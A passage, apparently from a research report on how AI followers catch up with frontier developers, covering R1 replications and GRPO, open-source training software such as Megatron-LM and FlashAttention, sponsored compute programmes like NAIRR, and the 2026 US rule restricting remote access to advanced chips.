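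Hugging Face divided its *Open R1* project into three steps. The project's page marks the first as complete on 26 May 2025, four months after R1's release. The project's seven-billion-parameter model scored 52.7% on AIME, compared with 51.3% for the small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, but it scored 4.5 points lower on MATH. Hugging Face trained the model on 350,000 solutions written by R1, so its success depended more on R1's open weights than on its published method. The page does not mark the other two steps, pure reinforcement learning and full multi-stage training, as complete.

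None of these projects rebuilt R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Of the 15 reinforcement learning projects that Zhang and colleagues tabulate, ten started from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models and three from small models that DeepSeek released alongside R1. Only Xiaomi trained its own base model. The published method covers the cheap part of the work, about 5% of what DeepSeek spent on R1 and its base model together, and open weights supplied most of the rest.

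This makes the two intervals hard to compare directly. DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics at full scale within 4.3 months of its release, knowing only that OpenAI had succeeded. After R1, small teams needed days to reproduce the effect and two months to match DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run. Publication evidently helped small teams a great deal, which agrees with Cottier's finding about GPT-3's details. It is less clear how much OpenAI's secrecy slowed DeepSeek. If OpenAI had published everything in September, DeepSeek would still have needed about 12 days for the training runs, plus time to prepare data, so the secrecy delayed it by at most four months.

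### How GRPO spread

GRPO spread from its original paper into other companies' models. DeepSeek published the method in February 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning, and used it for R1 a year later. Within two weeks of R1's release, Hugging Face had added GRPO to TRL, its free library for training language models, so anyone could run it with a few lines of code.

By May 2025, five of the 15 projects in Zhang and colleagues' table used GRPO itself. They included MiMo, from the phone maker Xiaomi, and a model from the Chinese company Skywork. Three more used modified versions, such as ByteDance's DAPO. Alibaba's Qwen team later produced its own variant, GSPO. In *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), researchers still used all three as the methods to beat. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and averaged its results on seven mathematics tests, allowing several attempts per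 problem:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.4 |
| GRPO | 54.6 |
| DAPO | 55.9 |
| GSPO | 56.3 |
| The new method, DA3PO | 62.1 |

GRPO accounts for most of the gain over the base model. The two refinements add less than two points in this test, although DAPO added more than four for a model twice the size. Researchers testing a new method have some reason to pick settings that favour it, so the last row deserves more caution than the others. The refinements are also public, so DeepSeek could use ByteDance's changes just as ByteDance had used GRPO.

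Other teams could probably have managed without GRPO. Three of the 15 projects, including TinyZero, used plain PPO, which dates from 2017. In DeepSeek's own tests, PPO nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning but took more memory and more experiments, so publishing GRPO mainly saved other teams compute. The R1 paper may have mattered more for its evidence that simple rewards for correct final answers were enough. The announcement of o1 had left open whether developers also had to grade each step.

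### AlphaFold 2

An earlier case from biology also shows how far a rival can get without a published method. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, won the 2020 CASP14 competition by a wide margin. DeepMind then revealed only the broad outline of the design. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months with a system called RoseTTAFold. The team knew which main components DeepMind had used, but not the exact architecture or the training techniques.

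RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on the competition's main measure of accuracy, against 90 for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that it used about half the training compute, $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP against $3 \times 10^{21}$. DeepMind published its full method on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published theirs, so the academics had built a good system from only the broad outline, though not one as accurate as AlphaFold 2. As with ByteDance's 17-point shortfall, the team had the main idea but lacked details, though some of RoseTTAFold's ten-point shortfall may come from its smaller compute.

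### Other explanations for R1's speed

DeepSeek published GRPO seven months before OpenAI announced o1, so it was already working on reinforcement learning for mathematics, and R1 may owe little to o1 beyond encouragement. After R1's release, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that DeepSeek had found some of the same ideas as OpenAI. If so, R1 is partly a case of independent discovery, and the 4.3 months between o1's announcement and R1's release do not measure how long DeepSeek took to learn from o1.

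The other possibility is distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had done this with their models. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI models. Those pages can't have included o1's answers, because the base model's data ends in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out. OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought, which would have been the most useful material for a rival to copy, though rivals could still see the final answers and summaries.

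One of the paper's reviewers, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told Nature that he couldn't be certain DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that the recipe probably works without them. The replications are good evidence that distillation wasn't necessary, but they can't establish what DeepSeek did. They also started from other companies' base models, whose training data may have contained text from stronger models.

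### How openness changed after R1

R1's success gave other Chinese companies a reason to release weights. By September 2025 people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model. Epoch AI reports that several Chinese developers followed DeepSeek's example. The clearest case is Baidu, which had been committed to closed models but cited DeepSeek when it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5. Baidu may have gone back to closed weights with ERNIE 5.0. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated DeepSeek and said OpenAI would bring some of its releases forward.

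Since mid-2024, before R1, Alibaba has released the weights of most of its models but kept the best ones closed. By April 2026, Epoch AI saw signs of a further shift towards closed releases. Neither Alibaba's policy nor Baidu's change of course shows that either company became more willing to publish methods, because these decisions concern only weights.

Meta moved away from open models. Zuckerberg argued for them in a 2024 essay, but Meta later reportedly discussed dropping its largest open model, Llama 4 Behemoth, for a closed one. In early 2026, reports said first that its next model, code-named Avocado, would have closed weights, and then that Meta planned to offer open versions eventually. In Raschka's December 2026 comparison, the best American open-weight model came from Amazon, while Moonshot was still publishing the weights of its strongest models.

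## Code records: what open-source training software saves

The teams that reproduced GPT-3 and R1 usually started from free software. Their published code shows which tools they used, and their papers often report how fast the tools ran, so it is possible to estimate roughly how much the software saved them.

### Why developers split a large model

A model with 175 billion parameters takes up 350 GB at two bytes per parameter. Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2024), in *Jurassic-1*, put AI21 Labs' slightly larger Jurassic-1-Jumbo at more than 356 GB, when the largest graphics processor (GPU) held 80 GB. Training needs several times more memory because the optimizer, the part of the program that decides how far to adjust each parameter, stores running figures for each one. A saved copy of BLOOM with those figures took 2.3 TB, seven times as much as the weights alone.

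A single chip would also be far too slow. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* that training GPT-3 on one Nvidia V100 would have taken about 288 years. Developers therefore spread the work over hundreds or thousands of chips, usually by combining data, tensor and pipeline parallelism.

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. At every step, the groups average the adjustments they have calculated, so the copies stay identical. This speeds up training but doesn't help fit the model into memory. The number of copies is also limited by the number of passages processed per step, which for GPT-3 was 1,536, so its training could not have used more than 1,536 copies.

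Tensor parallelism splits each layer of the model across several chips. A layer mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, so eight chips can each hold an eighth of a table and do an eighth of the multiplication. The chips then have to combine their partial results, twice per layer on the way through the model and twice on the way back. This requires very fast connections, so developers generally use tensor parallelism only among chips inside one server.

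Pipeline parallelism works like an assembly line, with each chip or server holding a few consecutive layers. If the text went down a line of 12 stages in one piece, 11 stages would be idle at any moment. The software therefore cuts it into microbatches that follow one another. With $p$ stages and $m$ microbatches, the idle time as a fraction of the working time is

$$\frac{p-1}{m}.$$

With 12 pipeline stages and 96 microbatches, each stage's idle time is 11/96, or about 11%, of the time it spends computing. Giving each stage two shorter, separate runs of layers halves the idle time but doubles the data the stages send one another.

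Nvidia tested this combination on a model of GPT-3's size with 1,536 chips, which held 16 copies of the model. Each copy used 96 chips, split into 12 stages of eight, and the eight chips in a stage shared each of its layers.

Microsoft's DeepSpeed adds a method called ZeRO. Ordinary data parallelism keeps the full optimizer state on every chip, while ZeRO gives each chip only a slice. Its most thorough version, ZeRO-3, also slices the weights, and the chips send one another the missing parts when they need them.

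### Which models used the code

Nvidia's first paper on the software, *Megatron-LM* (2019), describes training a model of 8.3 billion parameters on 512 chips. Within three years, four other organisations had used the code to build larger models.

| Model | Chips | Megatron-LM | DeepSpeed | Trillion operations per second per chip | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | over 800 | Yes | Yes | not given | not given |
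| GPT-NeoX-20B | 96 | Yes | Yes | 117 | 38% |
| OPT-175B | 992 | Yes | No | 147 | 47% |
| BLOOM | 384 | Yes | Yes | 156 | 50% |

The developers used different parts of the open-source code. According to *BLOOM* (2022), Megatron-LM supplied the model code, tensor parallelism and data loading, and DeepSpeed supplied ZeRO and the pipeline. According to *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), Meta combined Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism with its own sharding method. Meta also took the settings for randomly initializing its weights from the Megatron-LM code, and during the run it switched to a newer version that was faster and made training steadier. The code therefore gave Meta some algorithmic details as well as speed.

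These records show that teams used the code, but not whether they needed it. Google and DeepMind trained PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla with JAX, Google's open-source tool, and PanGu-alpha's developers used the Chinese framework MindSpore. Laboratories with enough engineers evidently had alternatives to Megatron-LM. The records also leave out any team that downloaded the code and gave up.

### What users reported

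EleutherAI's Sid Black called Megatron-LM "really fast", but found both it and DeepSpeed frustrating and slow to extend. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wanted to compare their model with Megatron-11B, an open model, but could not get its published code to work. AI21 Labs needed more than packages such as DeepSpeed to handle numbers that grew too large, cope with failing hardware and save its training progress, but left its solutions out of its paper.

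The fullest account is Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, which thanks Microsoft's DeepSpeed developers for spending many weeks on the project's needs and Nvidia's developers for answering numerous questions. Even with this help, more than half a dozen Hugging Face employees worked on the training full time.

Before BLOOM, the group had spent several months on a 104-billion-parameter model that never trained properly. The group blamed the number format, which can't represent anything above about 65,500, so intermediate results overflowed. Another format of the same size, bfloat16, covers a far wider range with less precision. One of DeepSpeed's developers wrote an optimizer for bfloat16 in January 2022, about two months before BLOOM's training began. Engineers at Nvidia and Microsoft also advised the group to switch formats, based on their experience training a 530-billion-parameter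 model.

Some faults appeared only when the group ran the program on all 48 servers. It froze until the engineers changed how it launched work on the chips. They describe the two months before training as the hardest part of the project. Training went smoothly, with one or two chips breaking each week and a few stoppages of five to ten hours.

Meta had more trouble with OPT-175B. Its engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures, and replaced over 100 servers. When the model's errors shot up, they went back to an earlier saved copy and made the training steps smaller. Meta's and BLOOM's engineers published their logbooks, so later teams can read about these decisions, but no program makes them automatically.

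Free software cannot stop chips from breaking, and larger runs use more chips. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) records 466 interruptions in 54 days, or nearly nine a day, when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. Hardware caused 78% of the failures. The Spanish developers of Salamandra, a family of models trained with Nvidia's free NeMo framework, had a similar experience on a smaller scale. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), they had dealt with the software bugs in preliminary tests, so most interruptions came from hardware, and somebody had to put the job back in the queue after each one.

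### What doubled utilisation saves

The 2019 version of Megatron-LM ran 512 chips at about 23% of their peak speed. In 2021, Narayanan and colleagues reached 52% on 3,072 newer chips with a trillion-parameter model. Better hardware explains some of the increase, but they also measured the effects of individual software changes. Merging small operations, so that chips fetch data from memory less often, made training a GPT-3-sized model 19% faster. Splitting a model badly between tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed.

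They estimate training time with the formula

$$\text{time} \approx \frac{8\,T\,P}{n\,X},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens (units of text), $P$ the number of parameters, $n$ the number of chips and $X$ the operations per second that each chip achieves. For each token and parameter, the model does about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out the adjustments. The other two repeat the prediction, because recalculating intermediate results takes less memory than storing them. A quarter of the work in their 52% is therefore repetition, and developers who leave it out will report lower utilisation for the same run.

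The formula works well for BLOOM. With 366 billion tokens, 176 billion parameters and 384 chips each running at 156 trillion operations per second, it gives a training time of 100 days, and the actual run took about three and a half months.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Suppose a team repeats this run on 1,024 of the A100 chips in the table, which have a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation, the run takes 61 days and costs $3.0 million. At 50%, it takes 30 days and costs $1.5 million. If the team also spends twice the cost of the run on experiments and failed runs, doubling utilisation saves $4.5 million in total. By the simple lead formula, doubling a follower's effective compute shortens its lag by 3.6 months when effective compute grows tenfold a year.

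The team can't repeat this saving, because utilisation can't exceed 100%. A team that already reaches 50% can at most halve its bill again, and in practice it will save much less. The team also still has to pay the remaining $1.5 million and find 1,024 chips.

How much a tool saves depends on the size of the cluster. Nvidia compared its three-way split with ZeRO-3 on its own, again for a model of GPT-3's size:

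| Chips | Days with ZeRO-3 alone | Days with Megatron-LM's combined split |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 90 | 84 |
| 768 | 74 | 43 |
| 1,536 | 74 | 23 |

With 384 chips, the better split saves only 7% of the compute. With 1,536 chips, at $2 per chip-hour, it cuts the cost from $5.5 million to $1.7 million. With ZeRO-3 alone, doubling the cluster from 768 to 1,536 chips did not speed up training, because the chips spent so much time exchanging data. Followers with many chips therefore had the most to gain from Megatron-LM, and extra sponsored chips are more useful to a team with software that can use them efficiently.

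Nvidia was testing its own product, and it did not try ZeRO-3 combined with tensor parallelism. Hugging Face later wrote that ZeRO-3 had improved so much that BLOOM's team might have chosen it. Both programs were free, so the table shows the value of a better free tool, but not what a team with no free tools would have paid.

### FlashAttention and vLLM

Much of a language model's computation is attention, which compares each token with the others. A passage of 1,024 tokens produces a table of about a million numbers. Standard code writes this table to the chip's large, slow memory and reads it back. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) computes the table in blocks that fit into the small, fast memory beside the processors. It keeps running totals instead of storing the whole table, and the result is mathematically the same.

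In one test, FlashAttention did more arithmetic than the standard code, 75.2 billion operations against 66.6 billion. But it moved only 4.4 GB to and from slow memory instead of 40.3 GB, and it ran in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

Savings on a whole training run were smaller and depended on the code being replaced. Training a small GPT-2 model took 9.5 days with Hugging Face's general-purpose code, 4.7 days with Megatron-LM and 2.7 days with FlashAttention. Nvidia had tuned its code for BERT, an older language model, to set a speed record, and FlashAttention cut that training time only from 20.0 minutes to 17.4. Teams that already have excellent engineers gain the least from such releases.

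vLLM, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2023, speeds up serving, which means running a finished model for its users. A model stores intermediate results for each conversation it is handling. Earlier systems set aside enough memory for the longest possible answer, most of which stayed empty. vLLM hands out memory in small pieces as the answer grows, so one chip can handle more conversations at once. Its developers reported two to four times the throughput of the best earlier systems at the same delay.

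Faster serving also makes reasoning models cheaper to train, because a model in reinforcement learning has to write huge numbers of answers.

### Releases since 2025

DeepSeek published several pieces of its own software in the last week of February 2025, a month after releasing R1. FlashMLA is fast code for DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention, and DeepEP handles communication in models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DualPipe is a pipeline schedule that reduces idle time by letting chips exchange data while they calculate. DeepSeek also released code for low-precision arithmetic and a file system for training data.

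FlashMLA drew on FlashAttention, and DeepSeek's serving software began as a copy of vLLM. In April 2025, DeepSeek said it would not release all of its serving software, because the code had diverged too far from vLLM and depended on internal systems. It offered instead to contribute separate features to existing open projects. Other teams got useful parts but still had to fit them into their own systems, and FlashMLA helps only teams that adopt DeepSeek's type of attention.

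Open reinforcement learning libraries switch between a serving program that writes the answers and a training program that updates the weights. ByteDance's verl library can use vLLM for serving and Megatron-LM for training. ByteDance built its DAPO run on verl and released the code. Hugging Face's TRL does a similar job. With these libraries, a team copying R1's method in 2025 could avoid most of the engineering, which helps explain how small groups got results within days.

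### Why the code needs constant work

Low-level software goes out of date when the chips change. Dao and colleagues warned that FlashAttention took a lot of engineering and might not carry over to other types of chip. They were right about Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Blackwell doubles the speed of matrix multiplication but speeds up the exponential units and on-chip memory by less. These now limit the speed of attention code, so FlashAttention-4 uses an approximation to avoid the slow exponential unit. *MpFA* (2026) finds that even code written for Blackwell's consumer version can't make full use of the data-centre version.

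Other organisations keep improving the open code. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), two of them from Meta, reworked the FlashAttention-4 design in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*. They gained 7.3% on average over 24 test cases, though one common type of calculation became 1.5% slower. *FLAMIA* (2026) describes how Yandex researchers improved a low-precision version of FlashAttention-4 that another group had released, then published the result. Followers can use all of this for free, but the gains are now a few percent of one part of training, far less than FlashAttention offered in 2022.

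### Leaders use the tools too

Microsoft and Nvidia used their own software to train the 530-billion-parameter model, spreading each copy over 280 chips, according to Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*. A follower that adopts such a tool narrows the gap only if the leader already had something as good in-house, since otherwise the leader can gain from it too.

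Some large companies have better training software than the open-source options. *MegaScale* (2024) reports that ByteDance's in-house system ran up to 1.34 times as fast as Megatron-LM, with utilisation 14 percentage points higher on 12,288 chips. By the lead formula, a 1.34-times advantage is a lead of about a month and a half. If that advantage is typical, open-source software had already removed most of the difference in utilisation between ByteDance and a team that could run Megatron-LM well.

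Knowing how to run training software well is harder to share than the code, as BLOOM's months of failed training showed. The help that rescued BLOOM came from conversations with the people who wrote the tools. A team without those contacts would have had to work from the code and the logbooks. Cottier ranked open-source tools below publicity and sponsored compute, and the measurements fit that order for a team without money. But for a team that has the chips and few experienced engineers, the tools may determine whether the project can start at all, which speed tests don't measure.

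### Coding agents

If AI systems could write this software on request, its release would matter less. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) tested coding agents on kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, and compared their attention kernels with FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4. On very short jobs, the agents' code was 2.0 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 on Blackwell chips and 1.55 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 on the previous generation.

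Most of the gain on Blackwell came from launching the work faster, as the kernels themselves were about equally fast. The jobs take only 50 to 100 millionths of a second, so the time FlashAttention-4 spends starting each one matters a lot. In one case, an unnecessary copy between the chip and the main processor took 38 millionths of a second and had hidden that the agents' kernel was already faster.

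Matching expert code is still a considerable achievement, since few engineers can write such kernels. But the best designs were already public, so the test can't show how the agents would do if Dao and his successors had kept FlashAttention secret. A kernel is also a small program with a clear test of success. BLOOM's worst problems, by contrast, appeared only after months of training or on 48 servers at once, so an agent would need the same expensive hardware to find them.

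## Programme records: who catches up on sponsored compute

Training software is of little use without chips, and several teams in the case studies got theirs from a sponsor, either as time on its machines or as money they could spend only on compute. Many programmes publish how many chips or hours they gave, so readers can compare a grant with the compute leading developers were using at the time.

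### The first sponsors

Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud gave researchers free access to TPUs, the company's own AI chips. Both student copies of GPT-2 relied on it. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, told Shevlane that Google wanted to test its systems and to see more papers that only TPUs made possible. EleutherAI also started on free TPUs, but they weren't enough for a model of GPT-3's size.

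CoreWeave, EleutherAI's next sponsor, planned to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to people training large models, but it had no machine learning engineers of its own. Connor Leahy, by then at EleutherAI, told Shevlane that the deal was for EleutherAI to work out what hardware such training needs, CoreWeave to buy it, and EleutherAI to train its model on it and release the model for free. A chip shortage delayed the shipments by months. EleutherAI (2022) held back the download of the finished model for seven days to thank its donors. During that week people could already use the model through GooseAI, a service that CoreWeave ran with a partner and advertised as up to 70% cheaper than OpenAI's equivalent. The sponsorship therefore gave CoreWeave a product to sell as well as a test of its hardware.

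Black and colleagues trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 472 billion tokens, in 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each. At six operations per token for each of 20 billion parameters (leaving out the recalculation that saves memory), this is $5.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 18% of GPT-3's training compute. At their reported speed, the 96 donated chips needed about two months for this run and would have needed more than ten months for GPT-3's.

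The finished model was weaker than the largest GPT-3, which OpenAI had offered to customers 20 months earlier. It averaged 49.3% on seven language tasks, compared with 54.0% for GPT-3. On a four-option multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, it scored 29.0% and GPT-3 scored 33.4%, so neither did much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

French public bodies sponsored BLOOM with a grant to use the Jean Zay supercomputer, worth about €3 million. GENCI (2022), the national computing agency, presented the project as open science that would help researchers everywhere to study language models. *BLOOM* reports 1,082,990 hours of compute. This total probably includes the four spare servers the paper mentions, since it matches 416 chips running for three and a half months. By the same calculation as for EleutherAI's model, the final run took $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about a quarter more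 than GPT-3's.

In China, state-backed laboratories helped companies in a similar way. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen took part in Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan and in PanGu-alpha, which also tested Huawei's processors and software on a very large model. The government-sponsored Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence took part in GLM-130B.

### Why they reached the level of 2020

Compute was the main obstacle for developers who followed GPT-3, and sponsors removed it only up to the amount of compute they donated. EleutherAI and BLOOM tried to match an existing model, and the leading developers moved ahead while they worked. Google announced PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, three months before BLOOM came out. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, which comes to $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, 6.5 times BLOOM's compute.

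A fixed compute budget also makes a team cautious. BLOOM's developers had enough compute for one full-size run, so they compared designs on models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and chose one that others had already scaled up with public tools. They left out mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token, because little public code could train them on GPUs. They also added a step that keeps the model's internal numbers in range. Their own tests showed that it made the model somewhat worse at unfamiliar tasks, but after the 104-billion-parameter model failed, they preferred a run that would finish.

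EleutherAI had even less room for error. Unlike a laboratory that owns its chips, it could not restart training when its engineers found a mistake in their code late in the run. They could only use small models to check that the mistake did no harm.

### A typical grant beside a frontier run

The US government launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years. A new five-year, $35 million award pays for an operations centre, which will run a portal and support users. The computing comes from public supercomputer centres and private donors. The National Science Foundation announced a gift of one million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips from the cloud company Voltage Park.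 Donors can also stop giving, and *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as on pause.

Michael and Middelkoop's guide for applicants includes a request they rate as excellent, for 50,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips and half as many hours on Intel accelerators. A GPU-hour is the running time multiplied by the number of GPUs, as the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain. Another sample request in the guide comes to 72,000 GPU-hours, so 50,000 is a reasonable stand-in for a typical full-scale grant. If the chips ran as fast as BLOOM's did, at 156 trillion operations per second, the A100 part would provide

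$$50{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 1.56 \times 10^{14} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The grant is an eleventh of GPT-3's training compute and less than 1/350 of GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, roughly 18,000 times the grant.

For most academics, though, 50,000 GPU-hours is a lot. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed university researchers and found they could typically use four GPUs for days at a time, and that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The survey spread by word of mouth and social media, so its respondents may not be typical. Four A100s running all year would give about 35,000 GPU-hours, and adding the grant would more than double that total.

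By the simple lead formula, the grant's extra compute saves the researcher 4.6 months if effective compute grows tenfold a year. That is nearly as much as a big laboratory would save by tripling its compute. Assuming equally good algorithms, the researcher would be 53 months behind Grok 4 with the four chips alone, and still 48 months behind with the grant as well.

A compute grant of constant size also shrinks by four-fifths within a year relative to the training compute of notable models, which doubles about every five months, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). NAIRR applicants may wait three months for a decision and another three weeks for access, nearly as long as the 4.3 months between the releases of o1-preview and R1.

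Pooling the resources would not be enough to match GPT-4's compute either. Voltage Park's million hours, on chips about twice as fast as A100s, would give $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, at most a ninth of what GPT-4 used. DeltaAI, one of the larger NAIRR machines, has 456 H100s and would need more than two years for a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, but NAIRR projects have to finish within 12 months.

The government makes much larger awards, but usually for other sciences. OLCF (2026), the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists an award of 470,000 node-hours to one physics project. Each node has four GPUs, so the award would cover about three training runs of GPT-3's size if the chips ran as fast as those that trained BLOOM.

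A team can do much more with a grant if it starts from open weights. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours to turn its base model into R1, about six times what the sample grant would provide on comparable chips. With that grant, a team could run many such experiments on a model a twentieth the size of R1. NAIRR requires recipients to share their results openly, so frontier developers can use any good ideas in them.

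### Larger grants to single developers

Some governments give far more compute to a single project. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL trained Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer, and released it in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Its developers reported that it rivalled other open-weight models on multilingual tests, but it used less training compute than GPT-4, released two and a half years earlier.

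India approved about 10,400 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) for its IndiaAI Mission in 2024, and part of the money subsidises rented chips. The mission gave the start-up Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months. If the chips ran without interruption at twice the speed of BLOOM's, they would provide $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about 700 times the sample NAIRR grant. Sarvam released a model of 105 billion parameters in February 2026 and compared it with DeepSeek's R1, then 13 months old.

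| Recipient | Date | Compute (FLOP) | A leading run at about that time | How many times larger the leading run was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | $5.7 \times 10^{22}$ | PaLM | 45 |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ | PaLM | 6.5 |
| Sample NAIRR request | September 2025 | $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ | Grok 4 | 18,000 |
| Apertus | September 2025 | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | Grok 4 | 80 |
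| Sarvam's allocation | 2025 | up to $2.0 \times 10^{25}$ | Grok 4 | 25 |

Apertus used 16 times as much compute as BLOOM, but the compute of the leading run grew about 200-fold in the same three years. Public sponsors were therefore further behind in 2025 than in 2022, despite spending much more.

European and British programmes divide their computing time among more projects. In 2024 the European Union gave four start-ups eight million GPU-hours, an average of two million each. At BLOOM's speed, two million hours come to $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. One of the start-ups, Tilde of Latvia, trained a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages. The EU's AI Factories now offer start-ups similar access to public supercomputers. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. A project using the whole machine could do a $10^{25}$ FLOP run in about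 ten weeks, but many projects share it.

Chinese cities subsidise compute with vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for rented chips. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them in 2025. A model's paper gives little evidence of whether its developer used vouchers, so it is hard to tell which models the scheme helped.

Ai2, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes its models' weights, data and code. In March 2025 it reported that its OLMo 2 32B beat OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on a set of academic benchmarks, eight months after GPT-4o mini came out. GPT-4o mini was OpenAI's cheap model at the time and well behind its best. The NSF and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million for open models in August 2025, so the award can't explain the result.

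### Whether access leads to better research

Sponsored compute could also shorten the lead indirectly, through the research that recipients publish. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. It found that papers with more compute tended to get more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which studied papers from leading language-processing conferences, is more sceptical.

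*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) studied which topics academics work on by counting compute-related words in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021. When these words became 10% more common in a topic, the share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.73%, and by 2.76% in language modelling. Academics moved towards research that needs less compute and towards work on open models that companies had trained. This suggests that a lack of compute changes what academics study, although companies may also have been hiring academics who worked on compute-heavy topics.

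None of these studies compares the same teams before and after they received access, so they can't show what effect a grant has. Even that comparison would mislead, because committees choose teams that are likely to succeed anyway. NAIRR's reviewers judge a team's experience and readiness to start, and Michael and Middelkoop advise applicants to show that they have worked at a similar scale. A fairer test would compare teams that narrowly won a grant with teams that narrowly missed one.

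*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites Epoch AI's finding that no notable model in 2024 came from academia, while industry produced nearly 90% of them. NAIRR was in its first year, so the finding is weak evidence about the programme's effect, but it shows how far academia was behind industry.

### The American rule on rented chips

The United States is now reducing the compute that Chinese companies can rent abroad. The companies pay for this compute rather than receiving it through sponsorship, but the reduction still tests how much compute matters to developers close to the frontier. American rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to companies based in China, but those companies could still use the same chips in other countries' data centres. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry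 and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. BIS (2026) now treats such rentals as a way around its restrictions.

Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. The rule also covers companies from Macau and the other countries under American arms embargoes, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops.

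The rule follows chips after their delivery. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre that starts to serve such customers above the limit needs a licence even for chips it already has. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also applies when somebody uses rented chips to train a model and supplies it to a Chinese company. Operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS will consider requests case by case, as VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports. ("SI", for superintelligence, is VOA's term for AI.)

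A company can do a lot of work within the limit. 750 H100s could perform R1's reinforcement learning in about eight days if they ran at twice the speed of BLOOM's chips. At that speed, they could match the $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP Epoch AI estimates for R1 as a whole in about six and a half months. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would take them 16 months, so a company under the limit could not train a new frontier model in a useful time.

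Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one. Chinese companies might therefore still rent smaller clusters at unconnected sites for experiments and for running finished models. A large training run spread across these sites would link them and bring them under the limit.

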